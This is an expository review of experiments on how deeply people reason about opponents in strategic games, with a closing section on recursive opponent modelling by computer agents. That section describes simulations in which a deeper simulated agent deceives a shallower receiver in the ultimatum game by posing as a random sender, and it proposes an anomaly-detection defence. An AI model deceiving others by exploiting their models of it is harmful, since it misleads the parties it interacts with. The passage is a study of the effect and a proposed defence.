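A player who can reason at most five steps plays at level 3 against an opponent who would stop after two steps, and at level 5 against one who would stop after seven. She knows that the second opponent reasons further than she can, but the most she can do is respond as if that opponent took four steps. The standard level-k model doesn't allow for such a player, since everyone in it believes that the others are at a lower level.

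Whether a player underestimates her opponent or reaches the limit of her own reasoning, her level-k choice is a best response to a level k−1 opponent. Researchers therefore cannot infer what she thinks of her opponent from a single choice. To find out whether her own limit or her belief about him stopped her, they have to change one and hold the other fixed.

### Teaching people the game

Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, changed people's reasoning limits by teaching them the game. In their tutorial method, a person plays normally, gets a short lesson on the logic of the game with no information about how people usually play it, and then plays again against someone who has not had the lesson. If her first choice depended only on what she expected from her opponent, the lesson gives her no reason to change it. So if she takes more steps of reasoning the second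 time, she had reached her limit the first time.

The experiment used a version of the 11–20 game in which players who make the same request both get 10 extra tokens. The best response to 11 is therefore 11, so the undercutting ends there. In the original game, the best response to 11 is 20, which starts the cycle again. The 180 players, all undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, faced a new opponent each time and learned no results until the end.

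In the main experiment, 120 of these students were labeled by either their field of study (mathematics and sciences, or humanities) or their result in a short test of strategic reasoning (high or low). Their choices showed that both sides considered the science students and the high scorers the stronger players. Eighty of the 120 took the tutorial, which explained how two infinitely sophisticated and rational players would both arrive at 11. The 60 students who were not in the main experiment took part in a second one without labels. The table gives the change in the average request after the tutorial. A fall of one token means one more step of reasoning.

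| Player | Opponent, who had no tutorial | Change in average request |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker label | Stronger label | −1.92 |
| Weaker label | Weaker label | −0.85 |
| Stronger label | Stronger label | −0.71 |
| Stronger label | Weaker label | About −0.3 |
| No label | Anyone | No significant change |

The students with the weaker label moved almost two steps when they faced a stronger opponent, so many of them had reached their limit. The science students and high scorers hardly changed against weaker opponents. They had already taken as many steps as they thought the opponent called for. (Alaoui and Penta call the small change in that row insignificant in one passage and significant in another.)

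The unlabelled students provide the most relevant evidence on whether people underestimate others. They knew nothing about their opponents, as in most guessing-game experiments, and the tutorial made almost no difference to them. Alaoui and Penta infer that people who have no information about an opponent generally believe they are more sophisticated, and so expect the opponent to reason less far. The experiment was designed to detect this belief. These 60 students had all scored in the middle half of a test, although they didn't know this, so their opponents were much like themselves and they cannot all have been more sophisticated than the rest.

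This inference rests on finding no effect among 60 people, and a larger group might have shown a small one. Suggestion seems unlikely to explain the tutorial's effect. The tutorial mentioned 11 as the answer, which could have drawn people towards low numbers, but that should have affected the unlabelled students as well. It also doesn't explain why the size of the change depended on the opponent as the model predicts.

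The results from the labelled groups do not fit the idea that everyone underestimates everyone else. After the tutorial, when most students could follow the logic to the end, the weaker group seemed to expect the stronger students to take more steps of reasoning than the stronger students expected of each other.

### Replacing the opponent's opponent

When stakes rise for both players and both take more steps of reasoning, each may be thinking harder because she has more to gain, or she may expect the other to think harder. Raising the stakes for only one player does not fully separate these reasons, because she may suspect that her opponent is responding to her higher stakes.

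Alaoui and Penta solved this problem by having the player with the high bonus play against a number that someone else chose in a low-stakes game against a third person. The person who chose the number didn't know about her bonus, so it couldn't have affected that choice, and any change in her own choice comes from her extra thinking.

A player who stops after three steps when the bonus is 20 plays at level 3 against an opponent who would stop after four. If her bonus rises to 80, she thinks six steps ahead. She can then see that the opponent, whose bonus is still 20, will stop after four, so she plays at level 5. If his bonus rises as well and she expects him to go past six, she plays at level 6. The model thus predicts that when only their own stakes go up, people play at a depth between those for low and high stakes on both sides.

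Among the unlabelled students, requests fell when only their own bonus rose, though the result was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). When the opponents' bonus rose too, requests fell by a further 0.55 tokens (p = 0.023). So these students took into account the opponent's incentive to think, and did not simply assume that he reasoned a fixed number of steps less than they did. The first result is a little hard to explain with the model. If the students could reason further than their choices required, as the tutorial suggested, then raising only their own stakes should not have affected those choices.

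The replacement also showed what players think their opponents think of them. In one treatment, a science student played against a number that a humanities student had picked for a game against another humanities student. The science students asked for more, and so took fewer steps, than when they faced a humanities student who knew he was playing a science student. They evidently expected humanities students to try harder against a stronger player. Humanities students in the reverse situation made no such distinction. The model predicts this too, because a player at her limit cannot respond to such differences.

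A later version under the same title, by Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), also concludes that neither cognitive limits alone nor beliefs alone explain why people stop reasoning where they do.

### Doubting that others are rational

A person may also stop reasoning early because she isn't sure that the others are rational. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, give the example of two lawyers who have often faced each other. One may have learned from experience not to count on the other to act sensibly, which has nothing to do with her own ability to reason.

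They studied this with ring games, which Kneeland had introduced in 2015. Each of four players has four options, and each player's payoff depends on her own choice and on the choice of the player before her in the ring. Player 1 has one option that is best whatever anybody else does. Player 2 only has to think about player 1, player 3 has to think about what player 2 thinks of player 1, and so on. These are player 2's payoffs in pounds:

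| Player 1's choice | Player 2 chooses a | Player 2 chooses b | Player 2 chooses c | Player 2 chooses d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 8 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| b | 14 | 4 | 17 | 6 |
| c | 4 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| d | 18 | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Player 1's best option is a. If player 2 is certain that she will take it, he chooses b and gets £16. But suppose he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will choose c, perhaps because her payoffs in that row include her lucky number, 6. Then b earns him £13.20 on average and d earns £15.20. If c is the only other choice he thinks she might make, he should choose b only if he is more than 90% sure that she is rational. A standard analysis would assign him a low level for choosing d, although he has thought about player 1 quite carefully.

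To distinguish such a player from one who hasn't thought about player 1 at all, Friedenberg and Kneeland had everyone play a second game that differed only in player 1's payoffs, which were the same four rows under different letters. A player 2 who thinks that player 1 chooses without any method has no reason to expect different letters from her in the two games, so he makes the same choice in both. If he changes his choice, he must have considered her reasons for choosing.

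In the experiment, 295 undergraduates from a subject pool at University College London each played both games in all four positions. Friedenberg and Kneeland excluded 27 who failed to choose the best option as player 1 and one whose choices they could not classify. Of the remaining 267, 49% acted as if they could not count on other people being rational, and another 32% counted on others being rational but not on others expecting rationality in turn. Yet half of the 267 responded to the others' reasons through all four positions in the ring, and 159 people (60%) followed others' reasoning through more layers than they trusted to be rational. Friedenberg and Kneeland call this a minimum because they read ambiguous choices in the way that made the gap between layers followed and layers trusted smaller.

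A second group of students played a variant that differed only in the order of player 1's payoffs. If people in the role of player 2 were simply making random mistakes, those mistakes should be equally common in both versions, but their choices differed clearly between the groups. For players 3 and 4 the differences were small enough to be chance, so the evidence is strongest for a single layer of doubt.

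The 60% figure does not mean that these people could have reasoned their way to the equilibrium. Alaoui and Penta note that an earlier version of this research, coauthored by Willemien Kets, counts any response to payoffs as evidence of thinking, whether or not the response is rational. A person can see roughly what someone's reasons are without being able to compute four best responses in a row. Friedenberg and Kneeland found that most people's doubts about others go beyond an inability to think about them, but not how many further steps those people could have taken.

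*Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin, 2018) tests whether people stop at a given level because of their beliefs about others or because they have reached their own limit. Subjects played ring games, some with simultaneous choices and some with sequential ones. In the sequential games, a player needs one extra reasoning step to make the choice that fits her level. A person who chose at level 2 because of her beliefs about the others can take that step, but a person who had reached her limit cannot. Chen and colleagues, summarising the version published in 2021, report that ability limited about half of the players at the second and third levels, and that the rest could have reasoned further.

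### Games where beliefs are no excuse

Another approach is to use a game in which no belief about the opponent can justify stopping the reasoning early. The simplest example is the two-person guessing game, where choosing 0 is weakly dominant. Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The two-person beauty contest*, stress that players need no repeated reasoning to solve it. Both students and economists at research conferences chose numbers well above 0 on their first attempt.

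Beliefs still matter a little here, because a player who is certain that her opponent will say 50 wins with 33, which makes 33 a best response to that belief. But 0 also wins against 50, and it still wins or ties if she is wrong about the opponent. Since no belief makes 33 better than 0, anyone who understood the game would have little reason to choose it. In Grosskopf and Nagel's sessions with students, about nine in ten passed up 0, and the likeliest explanation is that they misunderstood how two guesses determine the target. That is a different limit from the number of steps they can take, since the solution doesn't require any.

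Ciril Bosch-Rosa and Thomas Meissner (2020) removed the opponent. In the design that Chen and colleagues describe, one person makes both guesses in a two-player game and collects both payoffs. Each payoff falls with the distance between that guess and p times the average. With p = 2/3, both guesses are exactly on target only if each equals two-thirds of their average, which is possible only if both are 0. Beliefs about an opponent cannot explain any other choice. Chen and colleagues point out that the method only works where the equilibrium also gives the highest total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, for instance, one person playing both sides would sensibly cooperate, although cooperation is not an equilibrium.

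Researchers can also ask people what they expect from others, but people who have to explain what they think others are thinking may reason further than they would unprompted. Friedenberg and Kneeland relied on choices alone for this reason. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski did ask, in a standard guessing game in 2014, and found that players differ in what they expect from someone who doesn't reason at all. A guess of 22 therefore doesn't always mean two steps of reasoning down from 50.

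### The four claims

Most first attempts in most of the laboratory games match one or two steps of reasoning, but a person's level describes only her choice in one game against one kind of opponent. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated the levels of the same people in two families of games and found no correlation between them. Chen and colleagues cite a later comparison of ring games and guessing games in which the correlation was 0.10. Chen and colleagues also found that people's levels were more stable when they knew they were playing against a fully rational computer, so some of the instability probably comes from changing beliefs about human opponents.

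The assumption that choices are best responses to beliefs holds for a good many people in games where the payoffs are easy to read. Only 27 of Friedenberg and Kneeland's 295 students chose an option as player 1 that no belief could justify. The assumption is much less plausible for the two-player guessing game, which is a reason for caution about the larger version too.

Some players believe that others reason less far than they do. The unlabelled students in Barcelona acted this way, and the doubters in the ring games thought it possible that others would choose badly. But about half of Jin's middle-level players had reached their own limit, as had many of the Barcelona students who faced someone with the stronger label. A player at her limit may think highly of her opponent and still play as if he were one step behind her. Players' beliefs about others also vary with the opponent, so they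 are not a fixed opinion that other people are less clever. Players who doubt that others are rational usually have less specific beliefs than the models assume, in which everyone else takes exactly one step fewer or belongs to a known mixture of lower levels.

The claim that *the others in fact reason further than that* has the weakest support, because a player needs to predict her opponents' choices, and they too may use fewer steps than they could. If everybody in a group could take five steps but expects the others to take one, they will all choose at level 2. Someone in that group who thinks the others can't take more than two steps underestimates their ability but still correctly predicts the numbers they choose.

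In the ring games, some players' choices reflected the others' reasoning through all four positions. Those among them who did not fully trust that reasoning to be rational would have earned more, averaging £14.61 against the choices the whole group made. The 44 who acted as if everybody were rational, believed everybody else to be rational, and so on to the end of the ring, would have earned £13.31.

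In the 11–20 game, some players underestimated the others. The 30% of students who asked for 18 would have been right if nearly as many people had asked for 19 as for 18, but only 12% asked for 19. If they had expected their opponents to go one step further and asked for 17, they would have earned 23 shekels on average instead of 20.4. Their opponents were also students, few of whom went past the third step, so a player who underestimated them was usually wrong by one step and lost a couple of shekels.

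## How people play against opponents they know to be stronger

A player could be wrong by more than one step against someone far better at the game than the Tel Aviv students were. Some researchers have therefore matched players with trained economists, people who had played before, or the top scorer on a test, and told them in advance that these opponents were stronger.

A player who learns that her opponent is stronger can still go wrong in two ways. She may not expect it to matter and play as she would against anybody. Or she may expect a strong opponent but not know what such a person will do, or how to respond. Her choice may be the same in both cases, but better information would help only a player who expects too little of her opponent, like Carla in the 11–20 game, and not one who doesn't know how to respond to a strong opponent, like Daniel.

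### Why the standard models do not cover this case

In both the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, a level 2 player considers only opponents below level 2, so neither model predicts what she does when she learns she is facing someone at level 2 or above. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, call this an "out-of-model" situation.

To predict what a level 3 opponent would choose, a player has to work out that choice herself, and best responding to it then makes her a level 4 player. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) point out in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* that anyone who can reason about an opponent taking a given number of steps can take at least one more herself. If a player has a real limit, she can believe that an opponent reasons beyond it, but she can't predict what that opponent would choose.

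Researchers have considered at least three things that she might assume instead. Suppose that she can take two steps in the guessing game with p = 2/3, and chooses 22.2 against people like herself:

| What she assumes about stronger opponents | Her guess against them |
|---|---|
| They are exactly one level above her | 9.9 |
| They are the deepest reasoners she can picture, one step behind her | 22.2 |
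| Their choices are as good as random | 33.3 |

To get a prediction from the model, Agranov and colleagues assume that a level 2 player takes stronger opponents to be at level 3, where they choose 14.8. She responds with 9.9, which is a level 4 choice. Agranov and colleagues don't find this strange, since she only has to apply the same calculation again. But if she could do that all along, her reasoning was never limited to two steps.

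Alaoui and Penta make the second assumption, that players act at their own cognitive bound when they face someone more sophisticated. The third, which Georganas and colleagues mention in a footnote, is that players know others may be more sophisticated but have no idea how such people choose, and so treat them as level 0. A player who does this chooses a higher number against experts than against her classmates. Learning that an opponent is strong could therefore lower a player's guess, leave it unchanged or raise it.

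### Undergraduates against graduate students and computers

Agranov and colleagues ran the guessing game in groups of eight with 329 students in classrooms at New York University and the University of British Columbia. Each student wrote down a number at the start of a lecture and got an envelope back at the end, with $10 in it if the student had won.

In New York, 91 students played one another. Another 99 each played against seven graduate students in economics, who had played the game among themselves a few days earlier. The instructions said that the graduate students had training in this kind of game. A further 85 students each played against seven computers and were told that the computers picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

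The computers are useful because players don't have to guess how the computers choose. Their numbers average 50, so the best choice is 33.3, or 31.8 for a player who remembers that her own number counts toward the average. A student who can take five steps of reasoning should choose the same number as one who can take only one.

| | Against undergraduates | Against graduate students | Against random computers |
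|---|---|---|---|
| Average guess | 35.1 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Median guess | 33 | 27 | 33 |
| One step (30 to 37) | 25% | 20% | 49% |
| Two steps (20 to 25) | 18% | 20% | |
| Three steps (13 to 16) | 8% | 5% | |
| Below 1 | 0% | 10% | |

Agranov and colleagues found that students guessed 6.5 points lower on average against graduates than against undergraduates. The statistical evidence is moderate, with a p-value of 0.078 across all guesses and 0.032 among students who seemed to take at least one step of reasoning.

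Almost all of the change in the table is in the bottom row, where one student in ten now guessed 0 or very close to it. The other guesses don't suggest that students generally placed the graduates one level above themselves. If they had, guesses near 33 and 22 should have given way to guesses near 15 and 10. But 40% of the students still guessed near 33 or 22, and fewer guessed around 15 than in the ordinary game.

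Those students certainly expected strong opponents, but 0 wins only if the graduates also choose numbers close to 0. In Camerer and colleagues' data, 136 game theorists chose 19.1 on average, which puts the target near 13. Someone who chooses 0 against trained economists may well be overestimating them.

### The same students against different mixtures

The 54 students in British Columbia each made eight guesses on one sheet. The first was for a group with seven computers and no graduates, the next for six computers and one graduate, and so on up to seven graduates. A die decided which guess counted for the prize. Comparing the eight guesses let Agranov and colleagues see how the same person responded as her opponents got stronger.

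| | No graduates | Two graduates | Four graduates | Seven graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who lowered their guesses (43%) | 34.3 | 29.1 | 23.8 | 16.2 |
| Students whose guesses went up and down (44%) | 46.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 45.4 |

Another 9% wrote the same number in every row, and a few raised their guesses. The average guess of all 54 students fell from 38.6 to 30.8. Agranov and colleagues also estimated τ, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, for each row. It was 0.81 when the opponents were all computers and 1.62 when they were all graduates. The students and the rules were the same in both rows, so τ can't measure the students' ability alone.

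The students who lowered their guesses behaved sensibly. They began close to the right answer for computers and lowered their guess by about 2.6 points each time a graduate replaced a computer. Their last guess, 16.2, is two-thirds of 24.3, so they acted as if the graduates would average about 24. (Agranov and colleagues give this expectation as 14.8 in one place and 24.3 in another, but the guesses fit 24.3.) Agranov and colleagues add that the students were mistaken about what the graduates had chosen. A guess of 24 is close to the winning number in a room of ordinary undergraduates. Perhaps these students pictured the graduates playing well against people like themselves, and forgot that the graduates had been playing one another.

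A sheet that lists the mixtures in order may lead students to think their answers should change steadily from row to row. Agranov and colleagues reply that 45% of the students didn't follow any such order, but this doesn't show whether the list influenced the students who did. A better reply is that students who faced only graduates, and saw no list, guessed 28.6 on average, close to the average of 30.8 in the last row of the sheet.

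The students in the bottom row of the table changed their guesses by an average of 16 points each time, in no particular direction. They did no better when all their opponents were computers, even though the instructions fully described how the computers would play. In New York, too, 51% of the students who played the computers chose a number outside the generous range of 30 to 37. Agranov and colleagues conclude that only about half of their students could take even one step of reasoning.

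Half is a large share, and the setting probably contributed, since the whole exercise took less than ten minutes, including the instructions. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, describe those who often fail to best-respond as a substantial minority. Whatever the exact share, knowing that their opponents are strong doesn't help these people, because a student who can't find a good reply to seven random numbers won't find one to seven economists either.

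### When players ignore the label

Some players don't adjust to a stronger opponent even when they could. *Competing Against Experienced and Inexperienced Players* (Slonim, 2005) reports two experiments with games similar to the guessing game, in which newcomers competed with people who had played before. At first, the newcomers played the same way whether or not their competitors had experience. They soon learned to take their competitors' experience into account, but the experienced players earned more money. The group's progress towards the equilibrium stopped whenever new players joined, presumably because the experienced players guessed higher to allow for them.

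Being told that opponents are experienced helps only a player who knows that guesses fall as people repeat the game, and newcomers haven't seen this happen. They may well believe that the others are better than they are without knowing whether to guess higher or lower in response. It would therefore be a little harsh to say that the newcomers underestimated the others.

Ignoring an opponent's label is also sometimes reasonable. Georganas and colleagues had 116 undergraduates at Ohio State University take five short quizzes: an intelligence test, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, a memory test, three trick questions on which the quick answer is often wrong, and a problem about buying a company from a seller who knows its value. Each student then played ten games against three opponents: a random student, the student with the highest quiz score, and the student with the lowest.

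Four of the games were new. In the simplest, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking one less than the other's number when that number is 4 or lower. Level 1 players pick 4, level 2 players pick 3, level 3 players pick 2, and players at higher levels pick 1, which is also the equilibrium choice. The other six games were two-person guessing games in the style of Costa-Gomes and Crawford.

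Some students played differently against the top scorer, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels of reasoning predicted which ones would. The quizzes also generally failed to predict levels in either kind of game. So a top score wasn't a reliable sign of deeper reasoning, and treating the top scorer like anyone else wasn't an obvious mistake.

Georganas and colleagues also found that players' levels were fairly steady across the four undercutting games but not within the guessing games. Which of two players reasoned further in one family of games did not predict which would do so in the other. If strength varies this much with the game, a player needs to know that an opponent is good at the particular game to expect strong play from him. The description "graduate students who have training in these types of games" is therefore much more informative than "the person who did best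 on the quizzes".

Agranov and colleagues describe a study by Bühren and Frank in which chess players played a guessing game, learned its target, and then estimated what the target had been among players with different chess ratings. Their estimates were only slightly lower for stronger players. They may have expected too little of strong players, or they may have been right that a high rating makes little difference, since chess players in the study guessed much like the general population.

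### Opponents whose strength is certain

A label always leaves some doubt about the opponent, more than an announced strategy or a perfect machine does. Devetag and Warglien, whose experiment Georganas and colleagues summarise, had 67 people play three games against a computer that always chose the equilibrium strategy. Finding the best response took several steps of reasoning. People who could remember longer strings of digits found it more often, although the correlation was modest (0.25, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Everyone faced the same opponent, so this difference came from the players.

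Researchers can also use training to find out what is holding a player back. In a bargaining experiment published in 2002, Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon had people bargain with robots before and after training, and told them the robots were rational. As in the Barcelona tutorial, better play after the lesson can't come from a higher opinion of the opponent. The Barcelona students who changed most were those labeled weaker who faced opponents labeled stronger, so many of them probably expected strong play from the start but didn't know how to respond to it.

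### "She is rational, but I cannot tell what she will do"

A player who knows her opponent is stronger expects him to choose well but can't say which choice that will be. Halevy and colleagues looked for people who think like this. The January 2025 version of their paper describes two games that a level-k player and a player who is sure only that her opponent is rational should value differently.

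In the first game, the participant has four options and so does her opponent. These are her payoffs, in Canadian dollars:

| Her choice | Opponent chooses A | Opponent chooses B | Opponent chooses C | Opponent chooses D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| b | 4 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| d | 13 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The opponent's best option depends on what he expects her to do. It is B if he expects a, C if he expects b, A if he expects c, and D if he expects d. Each of his options is therefore best under some expectation, so she can't rule any out just by knowing that he is rational.

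A level-k player does not have this problem. She starts by assuming that her opponent looks only at his own payoffs, so he will pick C, which has both his highest average and his highest single payoff. She would respond with a. An opponent who anticipates this picks B, and she would respond with b. If he anticipates that too, he picks C again. However many steps she takes, she expects B or C. Since she gets 12 or 13 from a against those two, and 14 from b if she is sure of B, she should value this game at more than $12.

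A player who is sure only that her opponent is rational can't rule out that he will choose A, in which case a earns her nothing. If she considers all four of his options equally likely, a is still her best choice, but it earns her only $9 on average.

In the second game, one of the opponent's options pays him more than the others whatever the player does. If she trusts him to be rational, she knows he will take it, and her best reply pays exactly $12. So a level-k player who trusts her opponent should prefer the first game, while one who trusts him but can't follow his reasoning may well prefer the second, where she doesn't need to follow it.

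The experiment took place online in April 2020 with 235 students at the University of Toronto. Each played both games, and two others, against two possible opponents. One was an undergraduate from any field, and the other was a PhD student in economics who had taken several relevant advanced courses. The opponents had made their choices in earlier sessions, so participants couldn't influence them and had no partner to be generous to. Participants then said, for each of a list of sure payments from $8 to $14, whether they would rather have the money or the result of the game. The payment at which they switched to the money shows how much the game was worth to them.

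Halevy and colleagues focused on the choices of people who had found the best reply in the second game. In 189 of these 343 choices (55%), participants valued the first game no more than the second, which the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models rule out. Some participants valued the second game at $12 or just above, which suggests they were confident that their opponent was rational. Of their 197 choices, 64% contradicted the models.

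The listed payments rose in steps of 25 cents, so a person could slightly prefer the first game and still give both the same value. This could explain 29 of the 189 contradictions, and excluding them lowers the share to 47%. The rise to 64% is partly automatic, because people who value the second game highly are less likely to value the first even more. Careless answers would also contradict the models about half the time, so a figure near 50% is weak evidence against the models on its own.

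Other results make carelessness an unlikely explanation. If participants had answered at random, their ranking of the two games against an undergraduate would have matched their ranking against a PhD student about half the time. The rankings matched for 72% of the participants whom Halevy and colleagues could compare. A preference for small games also seems unlikely to explain the choices. The second game has three options instead of four, but two other games of the same size, with the same payoffs for the participant, did not attract people in the same way. When Halevy and colleagues set aside people who seemed to prefer small games or games with a simple equilibrium, about half of the remaining choices still contradicted the models.

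Participants could also write notes about their reasoning. In the first game, about half of the notes by people who trusted their opponent's rationality stated or implied that his choice was predictable. These people preferred the first game 42% of the time, compared with 26% for those whose notes did not. Halevy and colleagues quote one participant's complaint, which opens an early version of the paper: "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

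The announced strength of the opponent had surprisingly little to do with it. Among the 144 participants who could be compared, these were the rankings:

| Ranking of the two games | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Fits the models against both opponents | 32% |
| Contradicts the models against both opponents | 40% |
| Contradicts them only against the PhD student | 12.5% |
| Contradicts them only against the undergraduate | 16% |

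Slightly more people are in the fourth row than in the third, where we would expect many people to be if stronger opponents were harder to predict. Halevy and colleagues also found that the people in the second row valued the first game relatively more when they faced the PhD student. Perhaps they trusted a trained economist to give the textbook answer but did not know what an undergraduate from any department might do.

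## Why a shallow reasoner cannot simulate a deeper one

Many of the Toronto students trusted the PhD student to choose well but couldn't say what he would choose. Computer scientists who write programs that play against each other have run into the same problem, and in their models extra effort doesn't solve it. A program that predicts its opponents by simulating their reasoning can only simulate opponents that reason less deeply than it does.

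### Models inside models

Computer scientists call such a program an agent. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) broadly defines a model of another agent as a function that takes in some of the history of play and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next move, its goal, or whether it tends to play aggressively. One of the oldest models, from 1951, only counts how often the opponent has made each move and predicts that the same proportions will continue.

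A more ambitious model treats the opponent as having a model too. The number of layers of "I think that you think" in it is the agent's depth of modelling. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, explain the idea with repeated games of rock–paper–scissors. Suppose both players have mostly chosen paper so far:

| Depth | Reasoning | Choice |
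|---|---|---|
| 0 | She has mostly chosen paper, so she will choose it again | Scissors |
| 1 | I have mostly chosen paper, so she will expect paper from me and choose scissors | Rock |
| 2 | She has mostly chosen paper, so she will expect scissors from me and choose rock | Paper |

An agent of depth k models its opponents as having depth k − 1. In de Weerd and colleagues' version, it also models opponents at every shallower depth and checks which model has predicted best. Agents below depth 0 have no model of anyone and only react to what has just happened.

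In the level-k model, a level 1 player has depth 0 because she responds to somebody who doesn't reason at all. A level 2 player has depth 1. Most people in the laboratory games acted like level 1 or level 2 players, which corresponds to a depth of 0 or 1.

### The limit on simulation

An agent's depth is one more than the depth of the deepest model it holds, so an agent A of depth 3 can't correctly model an opponent B of depth 4. B chooses its move by working out what A will do, so a correct model of B has to include B's model of A and therefore has depth 4. If A held that model, A would have depth 5. Two agents of equal depth can't correctly model each other either, since each would have to be one layer deeper than the other.

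Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, take the result that a shallow reasoner cannot simulate a deeper one from a framework that Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi published in 2005, and trace the problem to self-reference. To model a deeper reasoner B correctly, a shallower reasoner A would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include the model of B that contains it. Alaoui and Penta's model similarly limits the opponents that a human player can imagine.

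The argument assumes that an agent's depth is finite and fixed, but people can sometimes go deeper when they have a reason to. After a short lesson, the Barcelona students with the weaker label took almost two more steps when they faced a stronger opponent. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, found that people negotiating with a program reasoned to depth 2 without prompting when the program also did. An agent that can add a layer can catch up with an opponent one layer deeper, although the opponent may add one too.

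The argument also assumes that the agent learns about its opponent only by Bayesian updating, which means adjusting the probabilities of the types of opponent it already has on its list. After each move it applies this rule to every type:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance that this type would have made that move

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and the agent then scales the results to add up to 1. The rule never adds a type to the list, so if every type explains the opponent's moves badly, the least bad one still ends up with most of the probability.

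An agent can avoid this limit by learning from its opponent's past behavior instead of simulating its reasoning. If B chooses rock 60% of the time, for reasons A could never reconstruct, A can still find this out by counting and choose paper. The shallowest agents in de Weerd and colleagues' negotiations learned this way. They recorded how often their partners had accepted each kind of offer, and by watching deeper agents they could come to behave as if they were deeper themselves. But counting takes many rounds, so it doesn't help someone who meets a deeper opponent only once, and it works only while the opponent's habits last.

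### A sender that passes as random

Alon and colleagues used computer simulations to show how a deeper agent can exploit this limit. Their main example was the ultimatum game, in which a sender receives some money and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The same two agents played twelve rounds. In each round, the sender received one unit of money and could offer any amount from zero to one in steps of a tenth.

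The receiver had depth 0, and its list contained three senders, none of which had a model of the receiver:

- A random sender picks each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability, whatever the receiver does.
- Two threshold senders begin with an offer close to nothing. If the receiver refuses, they offer more, until they would keep no more than their threshold, which is 10% of the money for one of them and 50% for the other. Once the receiver accepts an offer, they repeat it until the game ends.

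The receiver should refuse a threshold sender's early offers, because refusing makes the sender offer more. A random sender won't respond to refusals, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers. A greedy sender would therefore like the receiver to classify it as random.

The deeper sender had depth 1, so its model of the receiver included the receiver's list and updating rule. It opened with a generous offer. Suppose that the receiver initially gives the three types equal probability, that the first offer is half of the money, and that the threshold senders choose with the same small amount of random error as the receiver. Each additional tenth then makes an opening offer about 2.7 times less likely from a threshold sender, and the first update looks like this:

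| Type of sender | Probability before | Chance of opening with half | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33% | 9.1% | 91% |
| Threshold of 10% | 33% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Threshold of 50% | 33% | 0.4% | 4% |

The sender then cut its offers sharply. A person would probably become suspicious, but under the receiver's rule the cut is further evidence that the sender is random, because threshold senders don't lower an offer that the receiver has accepted.

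The low offers that follow don't help the receiver either. A random sender makes each of the eleven possible offers with equal probability, so a tenth in every round is as likely as any other particular sequence. A random sender would offer two tenths or less eleven times in a row only about once in 1.6 million attempts, but the receiver doesn't calculate this. It only compares the types on its list, and the random sender remains the best of the three.

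In the simulations, the receiver rated the random type as most probable throughout the twelve rounds. Alon and colleagues measured the deception by comparing what the receiver got with what it expected. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected when the sender's threshold was 10%, and 70% more when it was 50%. A receiver that is sure it faces a random sender expects half of the money, so these figures would mean that the sender kept roughly 70% to 85%. The receiver didn't change its behaviour in response.

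The receiver would have caught the trick if its list had included a fourth type, a sender that imitates a random one. But such a sender imitates because it expects the receiver to fall for it, so modelling that sender requires a model of the receiver, which a receiver of depth 0 can't have. Alon and colleagues propose a defence in which the receiver stops cooperating when it notices that none of its types fits.

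No people took part in these simulations, and the setting favoured the sender. The sender had an accurate copy of the receiver, including its error rate, while the receiver considered only three types. The result shows that a one-layer difference in depth can be enough for systematic deception, but the simulations don't measure how often this would work on people. A receiver who refused small offers out of annoyance would be enough to disrupt the plan, because the sender's copy of it would be wrong.

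Alon and colleagues report the same pattern in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. They also describe earlier work in which a simulated buyer feigned interest in an item it didn't want. The seller misjudged the buyer's tastes and offered the item the buyer did want at a lower price.

### Lying to a mixed audience

The economist Vincent Crawford studied deception by more sophisticated players in his 2003 article *Lying for Strategic Advantage*. In his model, one player can send the other a free message about what she intends to do, just before a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players are fully rational and know it, the receiver ignores the message, because believing it would give the sender a reason to lie.

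Crawford then assumed that some players are less sophisticated, such as senders who tell the truth and receivers who believe what they hear. Messages now have an effect, and a rational sender can profit by lying to the receivers who will believe her. His main example was the Allied effort to convince Germany in 1944 that the invasion of France would come at Calais rather than in Normandy.

Unlike Alon and colleagues' receiver, a rational receiver in Crawford's model knows that some senders lie, and roughly how many. In many versions of the model, rational players exploit less sophisticated ones and are never fooled themselves. In other versions, where rational players are common enough, they randomise in a way that makes believing a message no worse than ignoring it, so gullible receivers are safe. How much a liar gains therefore depends on who else is playing, as well as on how much more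 sophisticated she is than her victim.

### What extra depth is worth

If one extra layer allows an agent to deceive its opponent, ten extra layers might seem to give it a decisive advantage. De Weerd and colleagues tested the value of depth in their 2013 paper by having simulated agents play against opponents one layer shallower. They used four games in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

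- Ordinary rock–paper–scissors.
- A version with five options, each of which beats one other option and loses to one.
- A version with five options, each of which beats two others and loses to two.
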